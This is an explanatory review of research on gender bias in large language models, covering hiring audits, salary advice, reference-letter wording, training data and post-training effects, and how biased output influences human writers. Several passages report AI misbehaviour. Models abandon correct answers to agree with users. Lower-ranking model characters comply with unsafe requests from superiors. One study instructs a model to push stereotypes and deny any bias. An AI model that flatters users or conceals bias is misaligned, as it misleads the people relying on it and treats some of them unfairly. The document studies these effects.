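Models often give way to users, so they could easily treat men and women differently. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models abandoned their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time. It also lists users' demographics among the factors earlier research has linked to sycophancy. But direct evidence on gender is scarce, and no large study covered here has run the test above with women and men.

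*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 people to test how past conversations affect models' replies. Adding a summary of the user's past chats made some models much more agreeable, with an increase of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users' demographics had no significant effect on how closely the models' political explanations mirrored their views. However, with only 19 men and 17 women, the study could have missed a small or moderate gender difference. The demographic result also concerns political mirroring, which is different from accepting a false claim.

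The other direct evidence comes from role play. *AI Will Always Love You* (2025) assigned genders to users and to Llama models acting as their romantic companions, then measured how far the users swayed the companions in abusive or controlling situations. Male users swayed male Llama 3 companions less than female users did. These models are old, and a fictional boyfriend's response to a controlling partner is weak evidence of whether an assistant would accept a woman's correction to a spreadsheet.

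A recent experiment could be turned into a better test with little change. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had answered correctly. It then added a statement supporting a wrong answer and varied the statement's source, using the user or an outside source, for example. Attributing the same statement to "my brother" in some prompts and "my sister" in others would show directly whether a model adopts one's mistakes more often than the other's.

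### Giving way to status

There is better evidence that models yield to people of higher rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had pairs of models play roles such as principal and teacher, or chief financial officer and accountant. One model tried to change the other's mind, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded.

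The higher-ranking speaker succeeded more often in all six models. The rate rose from 25.0% to 30.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 15.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5. People agreed with the judge's verdicts about 80% of the time, so the smaller differences are less certain. Lower-ranking characters were also more likely to comply with unsafe requests from their superiors.

Vijjini and colleagues set status through job roles and did not vary gender, so their results can't show whether models defer more to men, but they do suggest one way this could happen. If a model gives an unnamed manager's claim more weight than an employee's, and assumes that a man is more senior than a woman with the same job title, it might also give his claims more weight than hers. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that models copy the dynamics of the human conversations they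 learn from, which would include any habit of taking men more seriously.

A stated rank could just as well outweigh gender, so that a female principal is as persuasive as a male one. Researchers could test this by running the same conversations twice, once with a female principal and a male teacher and once with their genders swapped.

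## Why do studies of different models and tasks disagree?

Studies disagree largely because they give models different tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked women's résumés above men's more often than not, but recommended lower salary targets to women. Small details of a test can also change the result. In one hiring study, swapping "Mr." and "Ms." in the prompt reversed a model's preference.

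The table lists the main results from earlier sections.

| Study | Task | What varied | Models | Who was favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and Chang | Letters, biographies, reviews | Name, gender and race | 3, including GPT-3.5 | Men, by 3 to 6 points in agentic sentences |
| Rickman | Summaries of care records | Gender in the record | 4, including Gemma and Llama 3 | Men's needs clearer in Gemma; no gap in Llama 3 |
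| Chen and colleagues | Stories about workers | Job, with gender left open | 10, including GPT-4o | Women, typically 65% to 80% of main characters |
| Finkley and colleagues | Stories about animals | Animal, with gender left open | 6, including GPT-5.1 | Males, 95% of gendered characters |
| Pauli and colleagues | Persuasive messages | Reader's stated gender | 13, including GPT-5 | Neither; warmer to women, more direct to men |
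| Tan and colleagues | Essay feedback | Student's stated gender | 4, including GPT-4o | Neither; wording shifted by about one point |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Everyday chatbot replies | User's name | OpenAI models up to 2024 | Harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases |
| Born and colleagues | Salary advice | Name and pronouns | 4, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Men, by $1,594 to $15,915 |
| Si and colleagues | Blame in intimate conflicts | Narrator's stated gender | 10, including GPT-5.4 | Women, by 23 points in full blame |

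The results in the table are in different units, so they can't show which bias is largest. For example, a gap of five points in agentic sentences can't be compared with a gap of $2,000.

### Hiring audits

Hiring studies address more similar questions, but their results still conflict. Several found that models score women slightly higher. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an audit by Jiafu An and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus*. They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned experience, education and skills, so a consistent gap between groups had to come from the names.

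All five models scored women higher than men. The gap was 0.45 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose scores also differed by race. Compared with White men, it scored Black women 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, a White woman's chance of advancing would rise by 1.4 percentage points and a Black man's would fall by the same amount.

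*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in healthcare.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between job candidates. Each model received 700 job descriptions from 70 professions. Each description came with two CVs from the same profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women significantly. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The preference disappeared when neutral labels replaced the names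 and neither gender always had the same label.

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) found in *FAIRE* that which gender was favoured depended on the model. They altered real résumés to suggest a man or a woman and had five models rank one of each. They reported average ranks, and with two candidates an average of 1.25 means first place 75% of the time. Converted this way, the results show that GPT-4o mini put the woman first 75% of the time, Llama 3.3 70B 62%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 37% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11%. The averages for GPT-4o, 1.15 for women and 1.50 for men, can't both be right because they should add up to 3. When the models scored résumés one at a time, the gender gap also varied by profession. GPT-4o, for example, favoured men's names in IT and women's names very slightly in human resources.

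Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured women in two of these audits and men in a third, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The two résumés in each FAIRE ranking came from different originals, whereas Rozado tested each pair again with the names swapped. Some of FAIRE's gaps may therefore reflect differences between the résumés themselves.

The order of the candidates could also affect the results. In Rozado's test, models picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time, a stronger lean than their lean towards women. If an audit always listed the man first, this could easily look like a preference for men.

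### Callbacks and wages

The clearest example of an order effect comes from *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), which tested six fairly small open models on 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each advertisement, the model had to choose whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", who were described as equally qualified. The table shows how often the models chose the woman.

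| Model | Original order | Order reversed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93.3% |

According to the abstract, most models tend to favour men, but three of the six chose women more often even in the original order. Ministral's choices depended almost entirely on the order, although it looks like the most sexist model in the first column.

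Instructions about personality also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 chose the woman 95% of the time when told to be very open to new experiences, and 11% of the time when told to be disagreeable. In the disagreeable role, it refused to choose for 64% of the advertisements, often on the grounds that choosing by gender would be discriminatory.

A model that often recommends women may still recommend them for lower-paid jobs. Gemma chose women most often in the original order, but the jobs it chose them for paid about 20% less than the jobs it chose men for. Ministral chose women for jobs that paid about 22% more, but it chose them for so few jobs that the figure is weak evidence.

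Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi therefore compared wages again after adjusting each model's cut-off so that it recommended women for half the jobs. The jobs for which women were recommended then paid about 57% less than those for men in Ministral, 48% less in Gemma, 13% less in Qwen, and 9% less in Granite and Llama 3.1, but about 16% more in Llama 3. The unadjusted figures describe what an employer would get from the model, while the adjusted ones compare how models sort women and men into jobs, and the two methods give opposite results for Ministral.

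Llama 3.1's choices followed familiar gender stereotypes, with women chosen for 31% of construction jobs and 50% of personal care jobs. Its unadjusted wage gap disappeared when the researchers compared similar jobs within the same occupation, so it did not favor men for the better-paid version of a given job.

### Do forced choices exaggerate bias?

Asking a model to choose between two people usually produces a larger gap than asking about each person separately. This explanation is well supported because two studies tried both methods on the same models.

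When Rozado had the 22 models rate each CV alone from 1 to 10, the gap in favour of women shrank to a Cohen's d of 0.09, and no single model's gap was significant. A gap that small means a random woman's CV would outscore a random man's only about 53% of the time. Ratings from 1 to 10 also produce many ties, which a model has to break when it must choose one CV. A model with a very slight lean towards women could then pick the woman in most of the close cases.

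Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast with stereotypes that disadvantage women. They tested eight models, all now old, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question gave too little information to decide between two people, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it couldn't tell.

They then gave the models a list of words and had them write one of two names or labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects equally between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven subjects were humanities, and five of the boy's seven were sciences. The score adds these two shares and subtracts 1:

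5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype. All eight models linked boys with science.

Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it judged one person at a time with a yes or no than when it assigned roles to two people. In the two-person test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Julia the wedding workshop. When it judged people one at a time, it approved, for instance, of female students studying science 91% of the time.

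The word scores helped predict the decisions. A one-point rise in the score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The workshop question also did not let the model answer that either person could lead either workshop, so it shows which way a model leans when forced to choose. That is relevant to hiring but much less relevant to a routine email.

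Forced choices also depend on whether a model reasons before it answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes, three of them about gender. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. OpenAI's o3, which reasons by default, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. Because o3 and GPT-4.1 are different models, reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

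The drop was especially large for well-known stereotypes, including the one linking women with family and men with careers. Perhaps reasoning lets some models detect a test of bias, which would explain why it doesn't help everywhere. Rozado found no link between reasoning and the preference for women, and in Si and colleagues' test of blame, reasoning widened one model's gender gap.

Free text avoids the forced choice, but researchers then have to decide what to measure. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write 1,860 very short stories about a man and a woman in places such as kitchens, gyms and hospitals. In public places, the man was more often the grammatical agent, meaning the one performing the action. Yet when GPT-4o labelled the characters' roles in the same stories, it classed 36% of the women and 31% of the men as leaders, and half the men as observers. Researchers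 who reported only the grammar would conclude that GPT-4 favours men, while those who reported only the share of leaders would conclude that it favours women.

### Has post-training overcorrected?

Another explanation is that developers overcorrected when they trained models not to disadvantage women in obvious decisions such as hiring. The same training might not change adjectives and tone, because a slightly warmer letter doesn't look like discrimination. This would explain why models can prefer women's CVs and still write less agentic letters for women.

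Gaebler and colleagues suggest that post-training may have caused the preferences they found, but say the cause is unclear. VoxDev names overcompensation and the training text as likely causes. Rozado leaves the question open. None of these audits tested these explanations.

Indirect evidence suggests that post-training may explain some of the disagreement. Men dominated the stories written by GPT-2 XL, which had no post-training, while women dominate those written by later models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) also found an advantage for men. It tested models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description, rather than models that answer questions. They favored résumés with White or male names over those with Black or female names in up to 85.1% of comparisons. These models may not have had the kind of training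 that makes a chatbot avoid discrimination. But matching texts is also a different task from choosing a candidate, so post-training may not be the reason for the different result.

Su and colleagues came closer to a test by comparing Llama 3 8B before and after instruction tuning, a stage of post-training. They tested whether the model associated each of 62 places more with men or with women. Tuning weakened the association with men for some places, but the main stereotypes remained. They also examined two reward models, programs that score answers during post-training, and found that both linked women with kitchens and men with garages. Developers may not have used these reward models for the chatbots in other studies, but the findings show that post-training can reinforce a stereotype as well as correct one.

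Salary advice is the biggest problem for the overcorrection theory. A recommended salary is as visible as a hiring decision, yet all four models that Born and colleagues tested recommended higher salaries to men than to women. Developers may have checked hiring and overlooked negotiation, but a theory that allows such exceptions would fit almost any result. Running the same hiring audit on an open model before and after post-training would test the theory properly.

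### Are larger models less biased?

Larger models are not reliably less biased. Bai and colleagues found that larger models tended to form stronger stereotyped associations between words, while bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. Rozado found that larger models were no fairer in choosing between CVs, and size made no consistent difference to the letters that Jung and colleagues collected.

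Su and colleagues contradict themselves about whether model size affects bias about places. They write in the main text that it has little effect, but in the appendix that larger models are consistently more biased. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 with the 72-billion-parameter version changed how often the model answered "men" by an average of 32 percentage points per place. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the 70-billion-parameter version changed it by 22 points. Those changes aren't small, but they don't show whether the answers became more stereotyped. Listing "women" before "men" in the question had a larger effect on the smaller Llama, whose answers differed by an average of 55 points from those it gave to other wordings.

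Model families differ more clearly in how strong their stereotypes are than in which ones they have. The six models in the study agreed fairly well on which places they associated with men or women, with correlations above 0.6 between every pair. But the small DeepSeek model leaned significantly towards one gender for 32 of the 62 places, and Microsoft's Phi-3 did so for all 62.

Newer models may be less biased at some tasks. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models were less biased by explicit signs of gender and race, but were still influenced by where applicants had studied. However, GPT-5 had a larger gap than GPT-4.1 in Pauli and colleagues' messages.

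### Do languages differ?

Many languages mark gender more often than English does, which might strengthen a model's associations. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) tested two models in Italian, using job titles that are the same for women and men. In one prompt, a manager and an assistant had talked on the phone because "she" was late for the morning shift. The models had to identify who was late, although "she" could refer to either person.

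The table shows how often each model chose the senior person.

| Senior and junior roles | GPT-4o mini, "he" | GPT-4o mini, "she" | Gemini 1.5 Flash, "he" | Gemini 1.5 Flash, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager and assistant | 94% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| Principal and teacher | 32% | 7% | 36% | 0% |
| Chef and sous-chef | 62% | 11% | 54% | 7% |

These are some of the largest gaps in this field, but they come from forced choices about only five basic sentences. Most of the study's 3,600 answers came from repeating the same prompts, so they provide little evidence about other sentences. The sentences also differed in what they implied. Both models chose the teacher more often than the principal even for "he", perhaps because a principal seems less likely to be late or to struggle with a work plan.

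Giachino and colleagues did not run the same prompts in English, so their study can't show whether Italian made the bias worse. In the 16-language test of persuasive messages described earlier, the differences went in the same direction in every language, but all the prompts were in English.

### Are studies that find no bias missing?

Published studies may lean towards finding a gender gap, though the studies discussed here did not measure this. Testing a model takes little money or time, so a researcher who finds no gap can easily drop the project or try other prompts until one appears. Readers of the published papers would not know this had happened.

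A milder problem is that summaries sometimes seem to overstate the bias in the results. Examples include the claim that most models favour men in callbacks and Wan and Chang's claim that models are often more biased than people. Findings of no difference do get published, but often alongside a gap in another model. Rickman, for example, found no difference in Llama 3 but a gap in Gemma. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi mention an exception, a 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues that found no evidence of racial or gender bias in résumé tests for teaching, construction and IT.

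The usual check for publication bias is whether small studies report larger gaps than big ones, which would suggest that small studies with null results went unpublished. This check requires a shared measure, which most research on tone and wording lacks. Hiring audits would be the best place to start, since several could report how often a model picks the woman. More researchers could also publish their hypotheses in advance, as Born and colleagues did.

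### How far behind is the testing?

Most of these studies tested models that developers have since replaced. Rozado's 2026 audit included GPT-4o and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Su and colleagues, also in 2026, reported tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are among the newest models in the research on gender, and all are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. They appear only in the studies of blame and salary advice. The evidence on reference letters, job stories and hiring comes from even older models, so comparing tasks often also means comparing generations of models.

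Older results are still somewhat useful, because an employer's screening software may run on an older, cheaper model for years. But they are a poor basis for predicting what a new model will do. Every model in Rozado's audit preferred women's CVs, but even that preference could shrink or reverse after a single change in training.

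## Do these differences affect the people who read or use the text?

These differences can affect the people who read or use the text. One experiment found that a strongly biased assistant changed what students wrote about women, and others found that a letter's wording influences whom people would interview or hire. However, none of the studies covered here follows an ordinary model's text through to a decision about a real person.

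Someone like Anna in the opening example misses out on a job because of her letter only if three things happen. The model writes her a warmer and less agentic letter than Daniel's, her manager sends it without correcting the imbalance, and an employer then prefers Daniel because of the wording. Even if one of these doesn't happen, the letter may still repeat a stereotype.

There is good evidence that text from at least the older models differs by gender, though the differences are usually small. They also appear in text that a recruiter might read. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models explained their hiring decisions about matched résumés. Every model used a higher share of warmth adjectives for the female versions, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and a lower share of agentic ones, by 0.33 to 2.09 points.

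### Do people keep the model's bias?

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased assistant changes what people write. They asked 123 students, mostly close to graduating, to write a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional graduate. Each student received one of four short biographies, in a male or female version that differed only in name and pronouns. The biographies balanced agentic experiences, such as winning a hackathon, with communal ones, such as tutoring.

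Forty students wrote without help, and the other 83 used Llama 3.3 70B. For 41 of those 83, the model had instructions to avoid stereotypes and suggest careers based only on experience, skills and interests. For the other 42, its instructions described men as naturally ambitious and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and supportive. They also required it to suggest stereotyped jobs and deny any bias.

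Hossain and colleagues used Wan and Chang's classifier to measure the percentage of agentic sentences in each essay. For comparison, they had the model write 800 essays by itself under each set of instructions.

| Writer | Essays about men | Essays about women | Gap in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, neutral instructions | 61.0% | 59.1% | 1.9 |
| Model alone, biased instructions | 63.1% | 28.8% | 34.3 |
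| Students without a model | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 |
| Students with the neutral model | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 |
| Students with the biased model | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 |

The gap in essays written with the biased model was 71% as large as the model's own. The model accounts for only part of this gap, because students who wrote alone also described women as less agentic than men. Using the biased model added about 12.5 points to the gap compared with writing alone, just over a third of the model's own gap. It added 21 points compared with using the neutral model, about two-thirds of the difference between the gaps of the model's two versions.

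The abstract reports a significantly larger gap with the biased model than with the neutral model or among students who wrote alone. The first comparison is solid, but the second is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.09 when calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. The evidence is clearer that essays about women were significantly less agentic with the biased model than in either other group, while essays about men changed little.

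The biased model also influenced which careers students recommended. Of the students who used it, 71% recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 45% of those who wrote alone and 39% of those who used the neutral model. Students who used the neutral model recommended male-dominated jobs to about 60% of both women and men, so their low figure doesn't reflect an even mix of jobs.

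No student reported anything unusual about the biased model's suggestions, although the question was optional. On a five-point scale, the biased model's users rated its influence on their career recommendation at 3.50, slightly below the 3.71 that the neutral model's users gave.

The main limitation is that the bias was deliberate and extreme. Its 34-point gap is many times larger than the three to six points that Wan and Chang found in models that weren't instructed to be biased. If a third to two-thirds of a five-point gap carried over, about two or three points would remain in the finished text, but people may treat a subtle bias differently from a blatant one. The students also had little reason to correct a plan for an imaginary person, whereas a manager who has worked with Anna for three years knows what the letter leaves out.

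Students could have the model write the plan and then edit it, so some of the bias may have been in sentences they left unchanged. Bias in those sentences wouldn't show that the model had changed the students' opinions, but an employer would read the same words whether or not it had.

Hossain and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues, which found no significant gender bias in peer reviews that students wrote in German with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions themselves had no measurable bias that could have carried over into the reviews.

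### Word suggestions on a phone

*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) found a different pattern with an older technology. In the study, 414 people each wrote seven short stories on a phone. While writing, 340 participants saw up to three suggestions for the next word, and 74 saw none. The suggestions came from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that is now obsolete. For each story, the researchers prompted the model either to follow a stereotype, such as making a doctor a man, or to go against it.

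The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference. Even the jump for presidents could be due to chance, because very few people in either group wrote about a female president. Counter-stereotyped suggestions significantly shifted the balance towards women for all three characters, but men still outnumbered them.

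One likely reason is that people wrote mostly about men anyway, so stereotyped suggestions could change little. They were also more likely to reject a word that would make the detective or president a woman. Baumler and Daumé estimate that for people to write 26% of detectives as women, the actual share in the United States, the model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time.

The experiment may understate the influence of suggestions, because the instructions warned people that they might lose pay if they rushed through by accepting only suggestions. A single word is also easier to ignore than a whole draft, which may be why stereotypes had more effect in the students' career plans. The suggestions affected how characters were portrayed as well as their gender. In some of the stories written with suggestions, female characters came across more positively than male ones but had less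 agency.

### Do readers judge people by the wording?

As described earlier, six psychology professors gave lower ratings to letters with more communal wording. This is weaker evidence about warmth than it first appears. Madera and colleagues measured communal wording by combining adjectives such as "kind" with a count of words about other people, such as "colleagues", "children" and "husband", so the professors may have reacted to mentions of family or teamwork. They were also reading real letters, which differed in many other ways.

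Wan and colleagues cite Madera and colleagues' study, among others, for the claim that readers see applicants described in agentic language as more hirable. But in that study, agentic wording had no significant effect on the professors' ratings. Madera and colleagues suggest that the professors may have relied on more direct evidence, such as a mention of the applicant's publications.

In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) controlled the wording more tightly by writing three versions of a reference letter's closing paragraph that differed in only three sentences. One version stressed ability ("bright and creative"), one stressed hard work ("extremely hardworking") and one was neutral. They showed all three to 514 academic economists, who chose the version most likely to make them interview a candidate called Julia or Thomas.

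In a second experiment, 959 college-educated participants chose among three candidates of the same gender, each with a different type of letter. The participants' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate had done in a quiz.

| Letter | Economists, Julia | Economists, Thomas | Online, women | Online, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 60.8% | 56.2% | 60.7% | 54.5% |
| Hard work | 20.9% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 31.5% |
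| Neutral | 18.3% | 17.9% | 11.3% | 14.0% |

Both groups strongly preferred the ability letter, and the preference was somewhat stronger for women. But when the economists rated how likely they would be to interview the candidate with each letter, the median was 9 out of 10 for all three. The wording could therefore affect the choice between two equally strong candidates but make little difference when a candidate is assessed alone.

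A worse letter doesn't always mean a worse outcome. Hochleitner and colleagues had other participants choose letters for the candidates, then combined those choices with the recruiters' decisions. Among economists, the choice of letters lowered women's chances by 2.0 percentage points, but recruiters favoured women over men with the same letter by 3.1 points, so women ended up 1.1 points ahead. When the letters came only from economists unfamiliar with research on gender gaps in their field, women ended up 4.7 points behind. In the online experiment, the letters slightly helped women overall. Across all participants, the gender difference in the letters chosen was not significant in either experiment.

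These experiments compare ability with effort, and a hard-working candidate isn't necessarily warm. The evidence that warmth itself makes an applicant less likely to get a job still depends heavily on the six professors.

A more assertive letter might also help Anna less than Daniel. Madera and colleagues cite research in which people penalise women who depart from the role expected of them, which includes being communal. Hochleitner and colleagues found that praise for ability helped women at least as much as men, but a letter can praise someone's ability without describing them as assertive. An experiment would need to vary warmth, ability and assertiveness separately to settle this.

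### Have decision-makers read model-written letters?

*Systemic Discrimination*, by Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), is one study of a closely related question. One of its two experiments shows how gendered language in recommendation letters can lead to discrimination in science and engineering jobs. This discrimination is "systemic" because it comes from the letter writer's earlier decision, so it can occur even if an employer treats identical letters the same way. According to Hochleitner and colleagues, the study uses language models to illustrate the effect on hiring.

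A more direct test would be to remove the names and pronouns from the letters that an ordinary model writes for Anna and Daniel, then ask hiring managers whom they would interview. None of the studies covered here reports this test with human readers. A second group could read the same letters with the names left in, which would show whether readers correct for the wording or add a bias of their own.

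People can reduce or increase a program's bias when they use it to make decisions. Baumler and Daumé describe a study in which Peng and colleagues had people match biographies to occupations with help from a gender-biased program. With one type of program, the joint decisions were less biased than those of either the people or the program alone, but with a simpler type they were more biased. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Wilson and colleagues in which a model's biased hiring recommendations changed people's decisions. However, a hiring recommendation is much more explicit than a few warm adjectives, so differences in tone may not have the same effect.

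Sometimes the reader is also a model. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models acted as recruiters and scored candidates from 1 to 10. When the job advertisement used agentic language, women's scores were about 0.8 points lower and men's about 0.3 points lower, though the difference for men was not significant. The experiment varied the wording of the advertisement, so it doesn't show how a warm or agentic reference letter would affect a model's scores.

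### What could a lower salary request cost?

Salary advice can cause harm more directly, because the reader can act on it herself. Born and colleagues did not test whether users follow the advice, but they cite research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation influence its outcome. Users might not object to gendered advice. Baumler and Daumé cite studies of college and career recommendations in which people preferred gender-biased suggestions to ones without the bias.

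A rough estimate of the cost starts with Born and colleagues' average gap of $5,820 in recommended salary targets. It also requires assumptions about what share of users follow the advice and what share of any extra request employers grant.

average cost per woman = $5,820 × share who follow the advice × share granted

If half of users follow the advice and employers grant half of any extra amount, the cost is $1,455 a year. The table shows the result under other assumptions, none of which comes from data.

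| Share who follow the advice | Employers grant 25% | Employers grant 50% | Employers grant 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $291 | $582 | $873 |
| 50% | $728 | $1,455 | $2,183 |
| 80% | $1,164 | $2,328 | $3,492 |

The highest figure is 12 times the lowest. The choice of model changes the cost by nearly as much. With both shares at 50%, the cost would be about $400 for Llama 3.3's gap and about $4,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

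The calculation also assumes that women and men follow the advice equally often, that employers respond to them in the same way, and that no one loses an offer by asking for more. An employer with fixed pay would grant none of the difference, so the cost would be zero. Where pay is negotiable and raises are a percentage of salary, the gap in dollars would grow every year.

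## Where do the differences come from, and what reduces them?

Most of the differences probably come from the text that models are trained on. Post-training changes how often women appear but leaves many stereotypes in place. Researchers have not found a method that reliably narrows the gap in wording across tasks, and telling a model to be fair can widen it.

Much of the evidence on causes comes from small open models, because their developers publish the training text and release copies saved at different points in training. These models are far weaker than the strongest models as of December 2026, whose training may work differently.

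### Patterns in the training text

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched the training text of the model OLMo 7B for 220 occupations. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model (the version before post-training) also wrote about men more than women in most occupations, and its shares of men and women across occupations closely tracked those in the training text.

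A stronger test is to train the same model on different text and see whether the bias changes. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text. They measured how often each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its opposite, so 50% means no preference. Removing Reddit from one mixture of sources brought the gender score closer to 50% on both tests.

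This is the most direct evidence that the training text matters, but the experiment needs repeating because Yahia and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture, and chance differences between runs can be large. Among ten other models that differed only in their random starting point, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

The timing also suggests that the differences come from the training text. In one small model, stereotyped preferences rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), while the model was still acquiring basic language skills. The preferences were stronger where the stereotyped wording was more common in the training text.

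None of this work measured warmth or tone. Researchers could do so by training two models, one without human-written biographies and recommendations, and comparing the warmth and tone of the letters they generate.

### Favouring the likeliest wording

A model can also exaggerate a pattern it has learned accurately. Suppose that when the training text describes a woman as "a ___ colleague", the missing word is "warm" 60% of the time and "skilled" 40% of the time. If the model picks each word as often as its probability suggests, its letters will have the same split. At a lower temperature, it favours the likelier word more strongly:

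share of "warm" = 0.6^(1/T) / (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

Here T is the temperature.

| Temperature (invented example) | "Warm" | "Skilled" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.185 | 90% | 10% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Researchers can detect this kind of amplification by comparing a model's internal probabilities with the text it writes. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which fill in the blanks of a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability to a story's manager being a woman, but only 21% of its stories about managers had a female manager.

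Two features of LLaDA's default method help explain this. It keeps the words with the highest predicted probability, which puts less likely pronouns at a disadvantage. It also tends to fill in other parts of the story before the first pronoun, and those parts make a male character more likely.

Most chatbots write from left to right, so this result may not apply to them. Qwen2.5 7B writes this way, and always choosing the most likely word raised its share of female characters only from 78.6% to 81.7%. That average could hide larger changes for individual jobs. For example, if nurses went from 80% female to 100% and mechanics from 20% to 0%, the average for the two jobs would still be 50%.

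Thaler and colleagues found some amplification in OLMo 7B's base model. The average job was 25 percentage points from an even gender split in the training text and 35 in the model's responses. Part of the increase may come from how they counted, because they discarded responses that mixed male and female words. Changing the temperature and similar settings made little difference, but the lowest temperature they tried was 0.7, which barely changes the split in the example above.

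These studies measured who appears in a text. No one has tested whether models similarly exaggerate the link between women and words such as "warm", although anyone with access to an open model's probabilities could check.

### Post-training

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers need to give the same prompts to a model before and after each stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) came close to this with OLMo 3 7B in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They collected 9,600 stories about people in 15 jobs, using prompts that didn't state anyone's gender. The last column below applies their odds ratios to an imaginary job in which the base model made half the characters women.

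| Version of OLMo 3 | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | Share of women in the imaginary job |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 50% |
| After training on example answers | 2.31 | 70% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 73% |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 | 76% |

The usual stereotypes remained, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least likely. The example answers don't explain the rise either, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of their mentions of these jobs were linked to men.

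However, the base model received the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions received an instruction, and some of the first jump could come from that difference. The estimates for the three later versions also overlap, so the steady rise is less certain than it looks in the table.

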